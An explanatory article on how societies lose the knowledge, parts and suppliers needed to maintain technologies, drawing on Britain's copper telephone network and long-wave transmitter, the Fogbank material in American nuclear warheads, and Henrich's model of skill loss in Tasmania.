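# Loss of maintenance capacity: how societies lose the knowledge needed to sustain the technology they depend on

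## What maintenance capacity is and what it means to lose it

Maintenance capacity is the people, knowledge, tools, suppliers and money that a society needs to keep a technology working, repair it and replace it. A society can lose much of this capacity and still use the technology every day, because machines often outlast the firms and workers who made them. Research on the problem comes from archaeology, the sociology of science, defence procurement, computing and other fields.

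Britain's analogue telephone network is in this condition. The Public Switched Telephone Network (PSTN), the copper-wire system behind traditional landlines, had 35.2 million lines at its peak in 2000 and 3.6 million at the end of 2025, according to the ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Mobile and Fixed Telecoms Modernisation Charters and Protocols* (2026). Callers still get a dialling tone, but suppliers no longer make spare parts for the network. Engineers maintain it with parts from sections that have already closed, according to the British government's customer guidance, *Moving landlines to digital technologies* (2025). Openreach, the BT subsidiary that runs the lines, writes in *Time for a big switch up as PSTN switch off looms* that skills as well as parts are increasingly hard to find. Less than two months before Openreach's switch-off on 31 January 2027, 1.4 million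 lines had yet to move to digital service, according to UA.News' *UK minister urges operators to protect vulnerable subscribers*, which cites a City A.M. report of a minister's letter.

### Four levels of capacity

Knowing how to work with a technology can mean being able to operate, repair, reproduce or redesign it. Operating it means running it from day to day. Repairing it means finding faults and fixing them with the parts at hand. Reproducing it means making a new one to the same design, including the parts. Redesigning it means changing the design when conditions change, for instance because a material is no longer sold or a regulator has banned it.

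Development economists have long used a coarser division. Bell, in *Innovation Capabilities and Directions of Development* (2009), separates production capability, the ability to keep making goods with technology already in use, from innovation capability, the ability to change that technology or create new forms of it. Bell was arguing against the view that developing countries need only choose and use technologies made in richer ones. A country that designed a technology can also end up able to use it but not change it, if it runs the technology for decades and lets the designers go. Two levels are too few to describe this case. The telephone network still has operators and people who can make some repairs, but the ability to make more of it is gone.

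The levels also depend on one another. Posco, the Korean steel company, assigned 400 engineers for several years to develop a new smelting process, and they are plainly a capacity for redesign. Bell also includes in that capacity the engineers and shop-floor workers who make small improvements to Posco's existing blast furnaces while running them, and observes that their skill is often hard to tell apart from ordinary production skill. If the furnaces closed, those workers would lose the place where they learn.

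Using, repairing and making a toaster require very different levels of knowledge. Anyone can use one, and a handy owner can replace a frayed cord. The psychologist Frank Keil describes what happened when the British designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make one from raw materials (*Everyday Technology Is Becoming a Black Box. Is There a Cost?*, drawing on Thwaites's 2011 book). Thwaites needed experts to tell him where to find the metals. A metallurgist warned him that even at the best mines, he would need about a ton of raw material to get enough of each metal for one toaster. His pickaxe was useless at an iron mine, where a veteran miner gave him 40 kilograms of ore. He built a furnace from historical descriptions of smelting, but it produced something like iron that was too poor to use, so he switched to a microwave-powered furnace. He also tried to make plastic and failed.

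Thwaites was one person, and probably no single person has ever been able to make an electric toaster from scratch. That ability is spread across mines, smelters, chemical works and factories that trade with one another. His experiment is therefore good evidence that the knowledge is widely spread, but weak evidence on whether a whole country could lose it. A thought experiment addresses that question better. Suppose that toasters last ten years, that those now in use are of evenly mixed ages, and that the world's last toaster factory closes today along with its suppliers. After one year, nine in ten of those toasters still work, and after five years, half do. Repairers may prosper for a while because every scrapped toaster is a source of parts. Reproduction stopped on the first day, but many households still have toasters, and by the time the scrap runs short, the factory's workers have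 spent years in other jobs.

The delay before the loss becomes apparent depends on how long the equipment lasts and how many spare parts are in stock. The delay is longest with durable machines, so more of the people who know how to maintain them can retire before anyone notices the loss.

### What capacity consists of

The knowledge behind a technology is partly explicit and partly tacit. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) defines explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so documents or computer files can convey it to a stranger. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes both definitions and adds that people gain tacit knowledge through their own practice or from someone who already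 has it, and that the teaching works best in person. MacKenzie and Spinardi used the distinction to argue that nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented" if their designers stopped work and trained no successors.

It matters for policy whether tacit knowledge could be written down or can only be learned through practice. A telephone engineer who remembers which cable serves the alarm in a lift could record that in an afternoon if someone asked. The same engineer's ability to hear that a line is about to fail may be impossible to write down, and the only way to keep it is to have a younger colleague work alongside the engineer. An organisation that treats all its undocumented knowledge as the first kind will produce manuals and wrongly expect them to be enough.

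Societies also lose explicit knowledge, such as records of what equipment is installed where. A radio signal controls some older electricity meters in Britain, and Ofgem (2026), the energy regulator for Great Britain, says the industry's data on this equipment is widely accepted to be incomplete and in some cases inaccurate. Old software can have both problems at once, when the documentation is out of date and only a few programmers still understand the code.

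Maintenance requires more than knowledge. Repairers need tools, including test equipment and the machines that make the parts. They need suppliers, who need suppliers of their own. They also need institutions that train newcomers and pay them before their work is worth their wages. Bell sorts the components of capability into physical, knowledge, human and organisational capital, and places a firm's links with customers and suppliers under organisational capital. Steady demand is a flow of orders rather than a form of capital, and it sustains the other components. None of these is a good substitute for another. For example, an engineer with complete drawings and thirty years of practice cannot restore a transmitter without the replacement part it needs.

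That example is close to a real one. The radio signal for the meters shared a transmitter at Droitwich, in the English Midlands, with the BBC's long-wave broadcasts of Radio 4. In a letter to the government, the BBC (2012) explained that the transmitter's future depended on a small number of remaining valves, the large glass tubes that amplify the signal. Nobody could predict how long a valve would last. It might be a thousand hours or ten thousand, and one then in service had passed a hundred thousand.

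### When a loss is harmful

Most lost capacity is not a misfortune. People stop making things they no longer need, and the skills disappear too. Britain's old telephone network was mostly abandoned deliberately in this way. The industry announced in November 2017 that it would retire the network, and calls now travel over the internet instead. Britain can still carry telephone calls, even though it has lost the ability to reproduce the older method. Whether a capability counts as lost therefore depends on whether it is described as a device or as a service, and the service is usually what matters to users.

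A shortage that higher pay would fix can also look like a loss. If a town cannot find electricians because they earn more in the next town, the skill still exists, and higher pay will bring it back within weeks or months. If nobody has the skill any longer, money can only pay for the years someone needs to learn it. A shortage gradually becomes a loss if it lasts until the last practitioners retire, and the vacancy figures may look much the same throughout.

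Neglect is also different from losing maintenance capacity. A city whose bridges rust while its engineers know how to paint them has a budget problem, and could start painting as soon as it funded the work. Campaigners see similar neglect in the copper telephone network. Digital Poverty Alliance's *DPA backs calls to delay digital landline switchover to 2030* (2026) attributes the network's weaker resilience to slower investment in copper in favour of fibre, and notes that the resulting faults then serve as a reason for the switch. The Alliance has an interest in this account because it wants a delay. But the account is compatible with the government's, since a supplier has little reason to keep a production line open for a customer that has announced it will stop buying.

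A loss is harmful when people still rely on the technology, nobody can supply the missing capability at short notice for an ordinary price, and no substitute is ready. Abandonment can become a harmful loss if the owner gives up a technology before its users do. The BBC told the government in 2012 that it would avoid reinvesting in long wave and expected the service to close when the equipment wore out. This was reasonable for radio, but in January 2025 more than 600,000 meters still relied on the long wave signal, according to Ofgem, and many of them controlled heating and hot water.

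### The test for each case

We can judge how serious a loss was by asking what people still depended on, what exactly was missing, and how much time and money recovery took.

It is hard to establish how many people still depend on a technology. The number of radio-controlled meters awaiting replacement had fallen to 314,935 by 30 May 2025, according to suppliers' data in *Government steps in to protect consumers with old energy meters*, and to fewer than 154,000 by January 2026, according to Ofgem. Yet when the industry withdrew the signal from about 20,000 meters, a significant number of the households never contacted their supplier. Ofgem infers that many of the remaining meters no longer control anything important, so the official count probably overstates how many households depend on the signal.

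Telephone lines pose the opposite danger, because people can lose track of who and what depends on them. Two million people in Britain rely on telecare alarms, the pendants and buttons with which elderly or disabled people call for help, according to the government's appeal *Telecare users and their loved ones across the UK urged to speak* (2025). Operators had to work with local authorities to find out who these people were. An Openreach director warned that firms overlook old lines in plant rooms and communications cupboards because no one realises what still depends on them, as ITPro's *Openreach issues last-ditch warning over legacy business lines* reports. The fire and rescue service began searching for its lines six years before the deadline and identified more than 5,000.

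An explanation of lost maintenance capacity needs to identify what was missing, such as a valve, a supplier or a group of people with a particular skill. "Expertise" is too vague, because the remedy depends on the missing part. Replacing a valve that is no longer available requires a manufacturer or a new transmitter, not training. It is also easy to announce the end of a system too early. In 2012, the BBC had confidence in the Droitwich transmitter only until the end of 2016, and could not guarantee that it would last that long. Radio 4 stayed on long wave until 27 June 2026. WorldDAB's *Radio 4 broadcasts on Long Wave end on 27 June 2026* (2026) reports the BBC's explanation that continuing would require significant investment to replace ageing equipment for a very small share of listeners.

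The time, money and effort that recovery takes are the best measure of a loss's severity, and they also help distinguish a real loss from a problem that resembles one. If a capability returns within a month of a pay rise, it was never lost. Recovery may mean regaining the old capability or replacing it with something else, and Britain chose to replace its old telephone network. The replacement will have taken more than nine years from announcement to switch-off, including a postponement from December 2025 over the safety of vulnerable users. According to the Digital Poverty Alliance, Openreach says it has trained 4,000 engineers just to support telecare users.

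The replacement seems to have restored reliability. Ofcom (2026), the telecommunications regulator, received 616 reports of resilience incidents (failures without malicious cause) in the year to September 2025, down from 1,518 the year before. It attributes a significant proportion of the fall to the move away from the PSTN. Some providers had also changed how they categorise incidents, so the true improvement is smaller than the fall in reports. The government's guidance gives more than 2,600 major incidents on the PSTN alone in 2024/25, so the two bodies must be counting different things.

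Another weakness of recovery costs as evidence is that they exist only where somebody thought the capability worth recovering. Where recovery looked too expensive and people went without, there is no cost to examine.

### Why capacity shrinks when the money moves

Hardly anyone pays for maintenance capacity directly. A firm pays its engineers to do this year's work, and their ability to do next year's is a by-product. When customers take their orders elsewhere, the firm loses that ability along with the work, usually quite fast, while people's dependence on the technology declines only as quickly as they replace the equipment they already own.

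A repair organisation has some yearly costs that stay fixed however small the network becomes, such as a store of parts, a test bench, a training course and a minimum crew. As users leave, each remaining user has to cover a larger share. Between 2000 and the end of 2025 the number of PSTN lines fell from 35.2 million to 3.6 million, so any fixed cost became nearly ten times as large per line. At 1.4 million lines it is 25 times as large. Operators can cut some of these costs by closing exchanges, so the real increase is surely smaller, but the cost per line still clearly rises. Openreach's rents for its basic lines effectively doubled between 2025 and late 2026, according to ITPro's *Time is running out to switch to digital phone lines, UK*. Part of the purpose was presumably to push customers off the network. Users who can leave easily do so first, and the cost then falls on those whose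 equipment is hardest to move.

The problem is worse when the people who pay for a system are not the ones who depend on it. The BBC maintained long wave for its listeners, and the meters used an ancillary data service on the same signal. As listeners moved to digital radio, the case for spending on Droitwich weakened, regardless of how many water heaters the signal still controlled. Electricity suppliers contributed to the cost of the signal, but until 2025 they split their share equally, whether they had many such meters or hardly any, and generators also paid a portion. A supplier that was slow to replace its meters therefore passed most of the expense to its competitors. Ofgem then approved a change that charges each supplier according to the number of radio-controlled meters it still has. This made continued dependence expensive for the firms that could end it. Such a charge is likely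 to be cheaper than building a new transmitter, provided that people have a substitute to move to.

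## Why written records are not enough: the evidence from nuclear weapons laboratories

Britain's telephone and long-wave systems declined because they lost users and funding, but the United States government still depends on its nuclear warheads and still pays for them. Its weapons designers have had access to the fastest computers in the world, and much of the science has been in print since 1945. If money and documents were enough to preserve a technology, the knowledge needed to maintain these warheads should have been safe.

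### The argument that people could uninvent the bomb

In 1995 most writers on nuclear weapons took it for granted that nobody could uninvent them. One group of prominent American scholars had compared their discovery to the discovery of fire. MacKenzie and Spinardi, who study the sociology of science and technology, disagreed. They made their case in an article that MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reprinted almost unchanged. The argument has four steps:

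1. Designing and building a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
2. Tacit knowledge passes from one person to another only when they work together.
3. If design stops for long enough, perhaps two generations, and nobody trains new designers, this knowledge disappears with the last people who had it.
4. Anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to repeat much of the development work, because the surviving documents would not tell them enough to make a copy.

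They call the last step reinvention. They accept that the physics in textbooks will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but see no reason in principle why re-creating a skill should be easier than creating it the first time. It may even be impossible to tell whether the recovered skill is the same as the original. Archaeologists have taught themselves to make stone tools, but nobody can fully check whether they strike flint as Palaeolithic toolmakers did.

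The argument depends mostly on its first step. Nearly every trade involves some tacit knowledge, and losing it does little harm if a competent newcomer can manage without it or pick it up in a few weeks. The argument therefore works only if weapons designers' tacit knowledge is both indispensable and slow to acquire. Most of the article is evidence for that claim.

### What the history and the designers suggest

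The physicists who planned Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs, expected a small job. Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because the work would be too easy. The first plan, drawn up in autumn 1942, provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much came from practical problems that the physicists had thought simple. They had to design equipment they had expected to buy from the armed forces. They also hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were used to handling very small samples.

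So the physicists' explicit knowledge was not enough, but they may have lacked only the explicit knowledge of other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the history suggests that tacit knowledge was also needed, though they admit that historians had not written it with this question in mind.

Their interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories are more direct evidence. Designers told them that a recruit with a background in the right physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. Designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but experienced people still had to judge which results to trust. One designer had tried to put all this judgement into a classified textbook and failed because "it's too dynamic". One interviewee estimated that the whole country had only about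 fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated about seventy.

Production workers also had undocumented skills, and learned to fill the gaps that every specification leaves. Materials went off the market, suppliers closed and new safety rules banned old substances, so a part made years later from the same drawings never exactly matched the original. When a component arrived with a scratch, somebody had to decide whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, dealt with 150 to 200 such questions a month for each weapon system.

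Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and saying that no computer could replace their judgement helped their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore looked at what people with the opposite interest said. Neither the minority of staff who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, denied the role of tacit knowledge. This makes the testimony easier to believe, but nearly all of it comes from people who had worked on sophisticated weapons, and simpler ones may require less judgement.

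The history of other countries' programmes provides an independent check on the designers' accounts. If documents were enough, a country that had them should have built a bomb much faster than the Americans did.

| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No earlier programme existed |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description from a spy |
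| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Los Alamos veterans and a manual they wrote from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No contact with an earlier design team |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | Soviet training and equipment, and some shredded but legible papers |

The Soviet and British teams both set out to copy an American design and took longer than the Americans had taken to create it. When the leader of the Soviet project requested 70 people for his design centre, officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. British planners in late 1944 expected an atomic research establishment, including its reactor work, to need fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

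Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, but as a group they had not taken part in everything the laboratory did. They knew clearly what the components were and what each should be like, but often not how to make them, so they had to work out many of the methods again. Their final design also differed from the one they had meant to copy, partly because they wanted different safety arrangements.

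The timings are weaker evidence than they look. They include the years each country spent producing nuclear material, which is separate from design, and they depend on how much money and urgency each government brought to the work. Britain had fewer resources than the United States, and other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to draw any estimate in years from the record. They also report that, as far as they could establish, the first test in every later country succeeded. This counts against their argument, because we would expect more early failures if the skill were so local and so hard to acquire. Livermore's first tests, in 1953, did fail even though its staff had access to Los Alamos's data, but the laboratory had chosen not to copy Los Alamos's designs.

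### How much of the argument survives the objections

MacKenzie and Spinardi qualified their conclusion. They noted that later teams would know the task was possible, could borrow skills from related industries such as nuclear power, and might accept a cruder weapon than earlier programmes wanted. The need for tacit knowledge therefore slows a return to the technology but does not make it impossible. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of a wider process in which a state also takes apart the materials, institutions and meanings that sustain a weapons complex.

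Knowing that something can be done helps a great deal. Britain's test in 1952 weakened the belief in France that only a superpower could build nuclear weapons. The American government's official history of the wartime bomb project, published in 1945, contained enough information about what had worked that the Soviet team could pursue fewer approaches at once. Almost anyone trying to recover a lost technology has the same advantage of knowing that others have succeeded. But this knowledge can also make them overconfident about how soon they will succeed, as American officials later were about a warhead material called Fogbank.

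The second step of the argument also has critics. Sims (2007) treats tacit knowledge as something people renew by interacting with one another. If that is right, designers do not simply carry a stock of skill with them until they retire. A laboratory that stopped testing weapons but kept its people working together on related problems would continue to produce tacit knowledge, and newcomers would acquire it. The knowledge would be at risk if the group broke up or ran out of shared work, which could happen well before anyone retired.

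This is a good correction, but it leaves open whether the renewed knowledge is still correct. The United States voluntarily stopped nuclear testing for three years from 1958. Older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that during this period people came to rely on their computer programs more and to believe them more, especially after some senior colleagues had left. When testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how much weapons change as they age. The staff had worked together throughout the pause and grown more confident, but they had missed this important error.

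The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so whether its laboratories can maintain them without tests has been an open question for much longer than it was during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. The anthropologist Gusterson (2005) describes laboratories training new scientists to maintain devices they cannot test, where even the choice of a new epoxy for an ageing weapon can frighten a design team. Since testing ended, the laboratories have used other programmes to keep weapons designers in practice. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, credits such work in *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) with giving Americans more knowledge of their warheads, and more confidence in them, than testing did. The added knowledge may well be real, but the confidence is poor evidence, since laboratory staff were also very confident during the earlier moratorium.

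MacKenzie and Spinardi used Iraq's nuclear weapons programme to answer another objection, that computers and archives now do much of what people once had to remember. The programme began in the mid-1970s. Iraq bought specialised equipment and software from abroad and searched the published literature thoroughly, but it still had no weapon by 1991. According to one assessment, the programme's critical weakness was a lack of skilled personnel. Other difficulties, including an Israeli air raid in 1981 and the amount of labour needed to produce nuclear material, also held it back, so the case shows only that purchases were not sufficient. The case is also more than thirty years old, and MacKenzie and Spinardi note that the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge moves as people build more skills into machines.

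Hundreds of boxes from Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made warhead components until 1989, are stored in a federal vault in Denver. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) reports that they hold laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical illustrations, and that the plant's staff documented everything as they worked. *You can't download a brain* (Gibson, 2023) reports that Los Alamos has also begun to record its experts on video, and the work of one of the laboratory's divisions includes preserving, protecting and sharing weapons knowledge (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). All of this must shorten any future recovery, but it helps most if the reader already knows the work. Gusterson found scientists wondering how to make sense of test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had long sat in filing cabinets.

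### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American warheads, including the W76, which the US Navy carries on submarine-launched missiles. The government made it in the 1980s at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. In the early 1990s, when nobody yet planned to refurbish the W76, officials decided to stop making Fogbank and dismantle its production facility. According to Godsberg in *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank*, one reason was that the material is extremely hazardous.

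In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, started a programme to extend the W76's life and needed the material again. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The only old facility that remained was a pilot plant for small test quantities.

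NNSA knew all this at the outset and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It sensibly planned to build a new plant early enough to allow two years of trial production, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop an alternative material in case Fogbank proved too difficult. But it carried out each part of the plan late or incompletely.

The new plant was due to open in March 2005 but opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in thirty years, so the people in charge had little recent experience of building one. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and to calibrate the instruments. NNSA and the contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied, and the agency imposed stricter ones at a late stage. The manager of the W76 programme could see the schedule slipping but had no authority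 over the construction. NNSA therefore had to relearn how to build such a plant as well as how to run one, and its plan had allowed no time for that.

Work in the pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, then stopped because NNSA moved the money to other warheads. When it resumed in 2004, staff found that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the product. The missing workers could presumably have passed on lessons like this, and a longer trial might have yielded more.

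NNSA had dropped the alternative material almost immediately. The Navy preferred Fogbank, which had a record in nuclear tests, and no one could show conclusively with the computer models of 2000 that a substitute would behave the same way. NNSA was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. Yet NNSA had itself warned, in a review of an earlier refurbishment, that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

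In March 2007 the final batches from the new plant turned out to have problems. NNSA declared a "Code Blue", which gave Fogbank priority across its laboratories and factories, but the first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was not ready until September 2008. The agency also returned to the alternative material. By then computer models had improved enough to give more confidence in a substitute, which lends some support to the view that better computing reduces dependence on old skills.

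A 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal explained what had been wrong with the material. According to the summary in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, most of the original staff were no longer available, so the new team reconstructed the process from historical records. Their product was purer than the original, but the material worked as intended only with an impurity that the old process had left in it. The team had to change the new process until the product was as impure as the original.

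The records evidently had not warned the new team that the impurity mattered. Its role may not have been tacit knowledge, though. Perhaps nobody at the old plant knew about it, because the process supplied the impurity without anyone having to think about it. In that case, neither retired workers nor recorded interviews could have alerted the new team, and only continued production would have preserved the result. Once scientists had identified the impurity, they could document it for their successors.

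The Fogbank episode supports one of MacKenzie and Spinardi's predictions, that people who try to copy a product without its makers may end up with something different. It is only a mild test of their larger claim, because they had in mind a break of about two generations and Fogbank production stopped for less than two decades. The agency, its laboratories and a pilot plant all survived, as did warheads containing the original material. The case also concerns manufacturing, so it provides little evidence about whether designers' judgement can outlast the end of testing.

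### Lost knowledge or bad management

GAO mainly criticised management. Its auditors observed that the year-long delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the programme's delay, and concluded that NNSA might have avoided the delay and the extra cost by following its own plan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation went further, arguing from the same audit that poor planning and managerial incompetence had at least as much to do with the trouble as any shortage of trained staff or modern facilities.

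In its formal reply to the auditors, NNSA conceded that its funding priorities had kept it from fully carrying out the risk plan for one of the weapons. But it publicly denied that it had forgotten the recipe for Fogbank, although the Los Alamos article was titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". In its public answer, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said that it had met the ordinary difficulties of starting a complex production line, and that the retirement of experienced staff had complicated the task. It also said that all the problems were now solved and that the new Fogbank was as good as the old or better.

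By then Fogbank had become the subject of a political argument, and few of those who discussed it were neutral. Advocates of new warhead designs had cited the trouble as a sign that refurbishing old warheads would not work in the long run. The Center opposed a senator's push for new weapons and new facilities, so its case was helped by an explanation that blamed managers. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, written by campaigners who look forward to eventual disarmament, took the Los Alamos article to show that officials had only needed to give production some emphasis. NNSA had to reassure the Navy and Congress that the new material would work.

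The two explanations are compatible. The loss of staff and records meant that somebody had to relearn the process. Managers' decisions determined how late that work began, and the delay seems mostly their fault. If the plant had opened on time, the team would still have had to find the impurity, but they would probably have met the faulty batches a year earlier and corrected them before the warheads were due, avoiding the scandal. A late plant would also have done less damage if experienced workers had been there to start it up.

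NNSA's denial weakens the case for tacit knowledge less than it first appears to. If the agency did have the recipe, then its staff followed it in a new plant, with new people, and still produced a material that did not work. MacKenzie and Spinardi would have expected this kind of failure.

### What the recovery cost

The cost most often given for Fogbank is $69 million. According to GAO, NNSA spent $22 million of this on the production problems themselves, $23 million on the alternative material, and $24 million on keeping Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby for a year, which included maintaining its technicians' skills. The agency therefore spent slightly more on keeping the Pantex workforce ready than on solving the production problems that had left it idle. Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* instead treats the $69 million as the money spent before NNSA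 rediscovered a workable process. Some later accounts give a total of $92 million, apparently by adding the $23 million for the alternative to the $69 million, which already includes it.

None of these figures covers the full cost of regaining the capability. The $69 million is an overrun, so it leaves out whatever NNSA had already budgeted for the new plant and the pilot work. It also leaves out what the Navy spent replacing ageing parts of old warheads while it waited. The overrun is hard to compare with the cost of the whole programme because NNSA's estimate of that cost went from $2.1 billion in fiscal year 2004 to $6.2 billion in 2005 and $2.7 billion in 2006. The estimates varied because the number of warheads to be refurbished changed and because the agency included overheads for one year. The overrun is a little over 2 per cent of the 2008 estimate of $2.9 billion.

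Accounts of how long the recovery took vary because they start from different dates. About a year passed between the discovery of the faulty batches in March 2007 and successful production in spring 2008. The recovery took about eight years from the decision to make Fogbank again, but that includes planning the plant, building it and diverting money to other weapons. Either way, the loss was moderate for an owner as rich as the American government, but a firm facing the same expense to repair an old product would probably have abandoned it.

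In the same years, NNSA also lacked another material, a plastic that it needed to refurbish the B61 bomb but no longer made. It tried to develop a replacement, which added $11 million to the programme's cost, but could not produce one that met the requirements. The military then relaxed a requirement dating from the 1960s, which allowed NNSA to use the original plastic, and the agency took what it needed from bombs it was dismantling. This supply was enough partly because the government had cut the number of bombs to be refurbished by about two-thirds. Like the telephone engineers who strip parts from closed sections of the network, NNSA met its immediate need from old stock but still could not make more.

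In 2009 GAO recommended that NNSA draw up realistic schedules, with time for unexpected technical trouble. It eventually closed that recommendation as not implemented, and found the same scheduling problem in several later warhead programmes. In 2020 a GAO director reminded Congress of Fogbank while discussing the next generation of weapons, which will need explosives that NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993.

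## When too few people practise a skill: population size and the loss of techniques

A group as small as America's fifty to seventy or so good weapons designers of the late 1980s may be large enough to do the work but too small to keep the skill from slowly declining, because it produces few learners who match its best member. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled this possibility mathematically in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). He wanted to explain why the people of Tasmania, who lived apart from the rest of humanity for about ten thousand years, seem to have stopped making some of their ancestors' tools.

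Archaeologists and anthropologists still disagree about whether the model explains what happened in Tasmania, or in prehistory generally. But its mathematics is simple, and it helps identify trades that could lose skills when few people practise them.

### How the model works

Suppose N people practise a skill, such as making fishing nets, and N learners replace them in the next generation. A number, z, measures how good each person is at it. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the older generation.

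Most copies are worse than the original, because learners see only what the expert does and have to guess the rest. A few learners guess well, or make a lucky mistake, and end up better than the expert. Henrich represents the results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its position depends on α, the gap between the expert's skill and the most common result among learners, and its width depends on β, which is larger when learners' results vary more. The long tail pulls the average above the most common result, so the average loss from copying is α − εβ, where ε is Euler's constant, about 0.577.

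Choosing a good teacher makes up for some of this loss. In a group whose skills follow this distribution, we can expect the best of N people to be ahead of the average by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Learners who copy the best person start with that advantage. The change in average skill over one generation, Δz, is the advantage minus the copying loss:

Δz = β ln N − (α − εβ) = −α + β(ε + ln N)

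Setting Δz to zero and solving for N gives the critical size:

N* = exp(α/β − ε)

A group smaller than the threshold size N* gets worse at the skill with each generation, even though every learner copies the best person available. The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to pass on. The same distribution of learners' skill also gives the share of learners who surpass the best teacher.

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Critical number of people (N*) | Learners who surpass the best teacher |
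|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 83 | 1 in 150 |
| 6 | about 230 | 1 in 400 |
| 7 | about 620 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 8 | about 1,700 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 9 | about 4,550 | 1 in 8,100 |

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the critical size by about 2.7, so complex skills need many more practitioners than simple ones. If a population falls from 4,000 learners to 1,000, a skill with a difficulty ratio of 8 starts to decline, going from a gain of 0.9β per generation to a loss of 0.5β. A skill with a ratio of 5 still improves, but its gain per generation drops from 3.9β to 2.5β.

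Henrich's example of a hard skill is arrow-making in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Making an arrow took 14 steps and seven tools, and small errors greatly affected how well it flew. Diving for shellfish takes strength and practice, but a diver probably gains less than an arrow-maker from watching an expert.

### The Tasmanian evidence

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and left a strait about 200 kilometres wide. When Europeans arrived, the islanders' toolkit consisted of about 24 items, according to Henrich. Aboriginal people on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets, spear-throwers and fishing spears with several prongs.

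Tasmanians may never have had some of the mainland tools, so the absence of those tools does not prove that they were lost. The clearest evidence of a loss comes from bone tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools became smaller and finer over the same period, as we would expect if they were easy enough for a small population to keep improving.

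Fish bones also disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago. Before that, fish may have supplied about a fifth of the islanders' meat. One archaeologist has suggested that the bones came from the stomachs of seals that people butchered, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that later layers contain seal bones but no fish bones, and that the argument does not depend on fishing.

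Henrich estimated N by starting with the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He left out children, allowed for the division of work between men and women, and then removed a further fifth for older people unlikely to learn anything new, which left about 800. At that size, the formula implies that any skill with a ratio of α to β above about 7.3 would decline. Henrich had no measurements of α or β for Tasmanian tools, so we cannot use this threshold to determine whether bone tools were difficult enough to disappear. He hoped that experimental archaeologists would supply the measurements.

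The tools may not have been worth making in Tasmania's cool maritime climate, but comparisons with other societies count against climate as the whole explanation. Henrich compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and had similar food. People there used bows, seal nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland, and their food-getting tools tied with the Tasmanians' as the simplest in a comparison of 23 foraging peoples. These comparisons involve only a few societies, which also differed in other ways.

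### Whom learners copy

In a 2006 critique, the anthropologist Dwight Read objected that the model covered only the imitation of physical movements, that nobody could find and copy the single best person in a large population, and that Tasmanian bands were isolated from one another. *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (Henrich 2006) replies that "skill" had always included knowledge, and that treating knowledge and technique separately leads to the same qualitative result. It also cites evidence of contact between bands: hunting with dogs spread rapidly across the island after Europeans brought them, and people used stone from a quarry 80 kilometres away.

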